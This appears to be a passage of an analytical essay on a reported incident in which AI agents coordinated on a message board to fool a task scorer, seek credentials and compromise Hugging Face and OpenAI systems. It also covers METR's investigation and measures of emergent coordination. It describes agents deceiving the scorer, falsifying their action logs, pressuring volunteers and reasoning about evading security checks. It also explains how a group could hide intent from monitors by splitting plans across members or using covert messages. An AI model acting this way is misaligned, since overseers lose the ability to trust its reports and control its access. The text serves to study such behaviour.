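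Orders may explain why some agents joined the attack, but only 25 of the 100 joiners cited an assignment. One agent took over the founder's research and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, but it was not a leading figure in the attack.

Habit is a stronger alternative explanation. OpenAI says that the research model was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, and one of its researchers told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that has learned to look for a board and take up any work it finds there is following something close to an interaction rule. Such a rule could explain why agents joined so readily, often with little thought about whether joining would help them, but not why the work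 on the board was about the scorer. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Two-thirds of the joiners also expressed interest in infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote about increasing the group's general capabilities. METR treats such access mainly as a means of cheating. One could test this by telling similar agents that nobody would check their transcripts. If they wanted only to get past the scorer, they would submit their flags and lose interest in Hugging Face, whereas agents that wanted access for its own sake would keep pursuing it. The investigators could not run this experiment on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

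### Whose goal it was

The agents do not appear to have used the board mainly to trade favours for their own benefit, although each was trying to pass its own task and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. METR found few explicit trades and no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Some agents also risked their own tasks in experiments that could help only the other agents. Recruiters for these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left and pressured those that hesitated.

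Volunteering is weaker evidence of a team goal than it looks, because many volunteers had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag believed that the scorer would fail it anyway. Suppose such an agent still gives itself a 2% chance of passing and thinks its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it expects to give up 0.02 passes of its own and add 3 among the others. It will volunteer if it values another agent's success even 1% as much as its own. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned similarly before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

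Another agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer to benefit the board. It estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10% and the likely benefit at less than 5%, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. The agents seem to have given some weight to one another's success, but the volunteers' actions don't show that they gave it much.

The group's goal also differed from its owner's. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

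### How far to trust each record

Agents write messages to influence their readers. One agent promised the board that it would sacrifice its run, then tried to put this off for two hours, so the promise was a poor guide to what it wanted. Names were also unreliable because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The investigators could usually solve this problem by tracing a message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

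Some agents here had learned to falsify the log of their actions so that it showed false commands or results. Observers would normally trust such a log more than anything an agent writes. METR found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

The agents meant to deceive a scorer they had only imagined. This counts as deliberate concealment under the earlier test of whether behaviour depends on who is watching. They also reasoned often about evading automated security checks, but rarely and weakly about evading people. A search found no attempts to manipulate their reasoning text, and much of that text was incriminating. Both are good reasons to trust it more than the messages or the log.

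The investigators mostly relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' reasoning, though about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objects that this method would fail completely if the models were colluding.

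Some records were missing altogether. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though agents had used improvised boards since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared software store, which wiped an earlier board. METR saw one transcript from before then, in which an agent finds a board already in use. The agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. OpenAI could redact the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the reasoning, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions were not important to its conclusions. These gaps matter little for explaining why agents joined on 11 July, but a great deal for judging whether the group wanted access for its own sake, because what it later did with that access would be some of the best evidence.

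### When the reasoning says less

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader is less able to tell from it what the model is doing. If an agent writes that it is breaking the rules, the statement is still good evidence that it is, but the absence of such a statement is now much weaker evidence that the agent is following them.

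Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden aim, and agents without one never write as if they had one. If an agent with a hidden aim reveals it in its reasoning 90% of the time, an observer who finds no sign of one can lower her estimate of the probability that the agent has one from 10% to about 1%. If such an agent reveals its aim only half the time, she can lower her estimate only to about 5%. METR's finding that agents seldom planned to deceive people also relies on the absence of such signs, so the same finding would deserve less confidence for a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

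A group can also divide its work so that no member's reasoning contains the whole plan. Another commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* expects future agents to spread incriminating steps among themselves, although most of the July transcripts were each enough to reveal the cheating. Agents might also give ordinary-looking messages a meaning that outsiders don't recognise. An observer who can't rely on the text has to infer the group's purpose from its behaviour.

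### Coordination without messages

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests whether groups of agents coordinate when they can't talk to each other. Each agent guesses a number, and the group tries to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all react the same way do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Suppose the target is 203 and ten agents start with a total of 230. When told that the total is too high, each agent lowers its guess by 5, which brings the total to 180. Each then raises its guess by 5, returning the total to 230. If nine agents had kept their guesses fixed while the tenth lowered its guess by 1 each round, the group would have hit the target after 27 rounds. The agents have to behave in different but complementary ways.

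Riedl's method looks for information about the group's future that is present in the group as a whole and absent from its members taken singly. In simplified form, one of the measures is:

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

V is some property of the whole group now, and V′ is the same property a round later. X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' present choices, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents start with random numbers, and whenever one switches between odd and even, so does the other. If V is whether their total is odd, it never changes, so V predicts V′ perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Knowing only one agent's number doesn't help predict V′, so S is 1.

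Suppose instead that both agents always guess high or both always guess low, and let V be whether the total is high. V again gives 1 bit about V′, but each agent alone also gives 1 bit, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. A positive score is therefore evidence of joint structure, but a negative score doesn't rule out coordination, since a group whose members all act the same way would get one.

Riedl compared three sets of instructions. Groups with only the basic instructions showed joint structure over time, but their members' guesses were not well aligned with the target. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another in pursuit of the target. Baselines without coordination did not reproduce these results. A line in the prompt can change how a group works together even when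 its members exchange no messages, so an observer who finds no messages can't conclude that the agents are acting separately.

In these experiments, though, Riedl had given the agents their goal and knew to measure the total. An observer of the agents on OpenAI's board would have to choose V herself. She might try the number of tasks passed or the number of machines the group controls, and either choice is already a guess about the group's goal.
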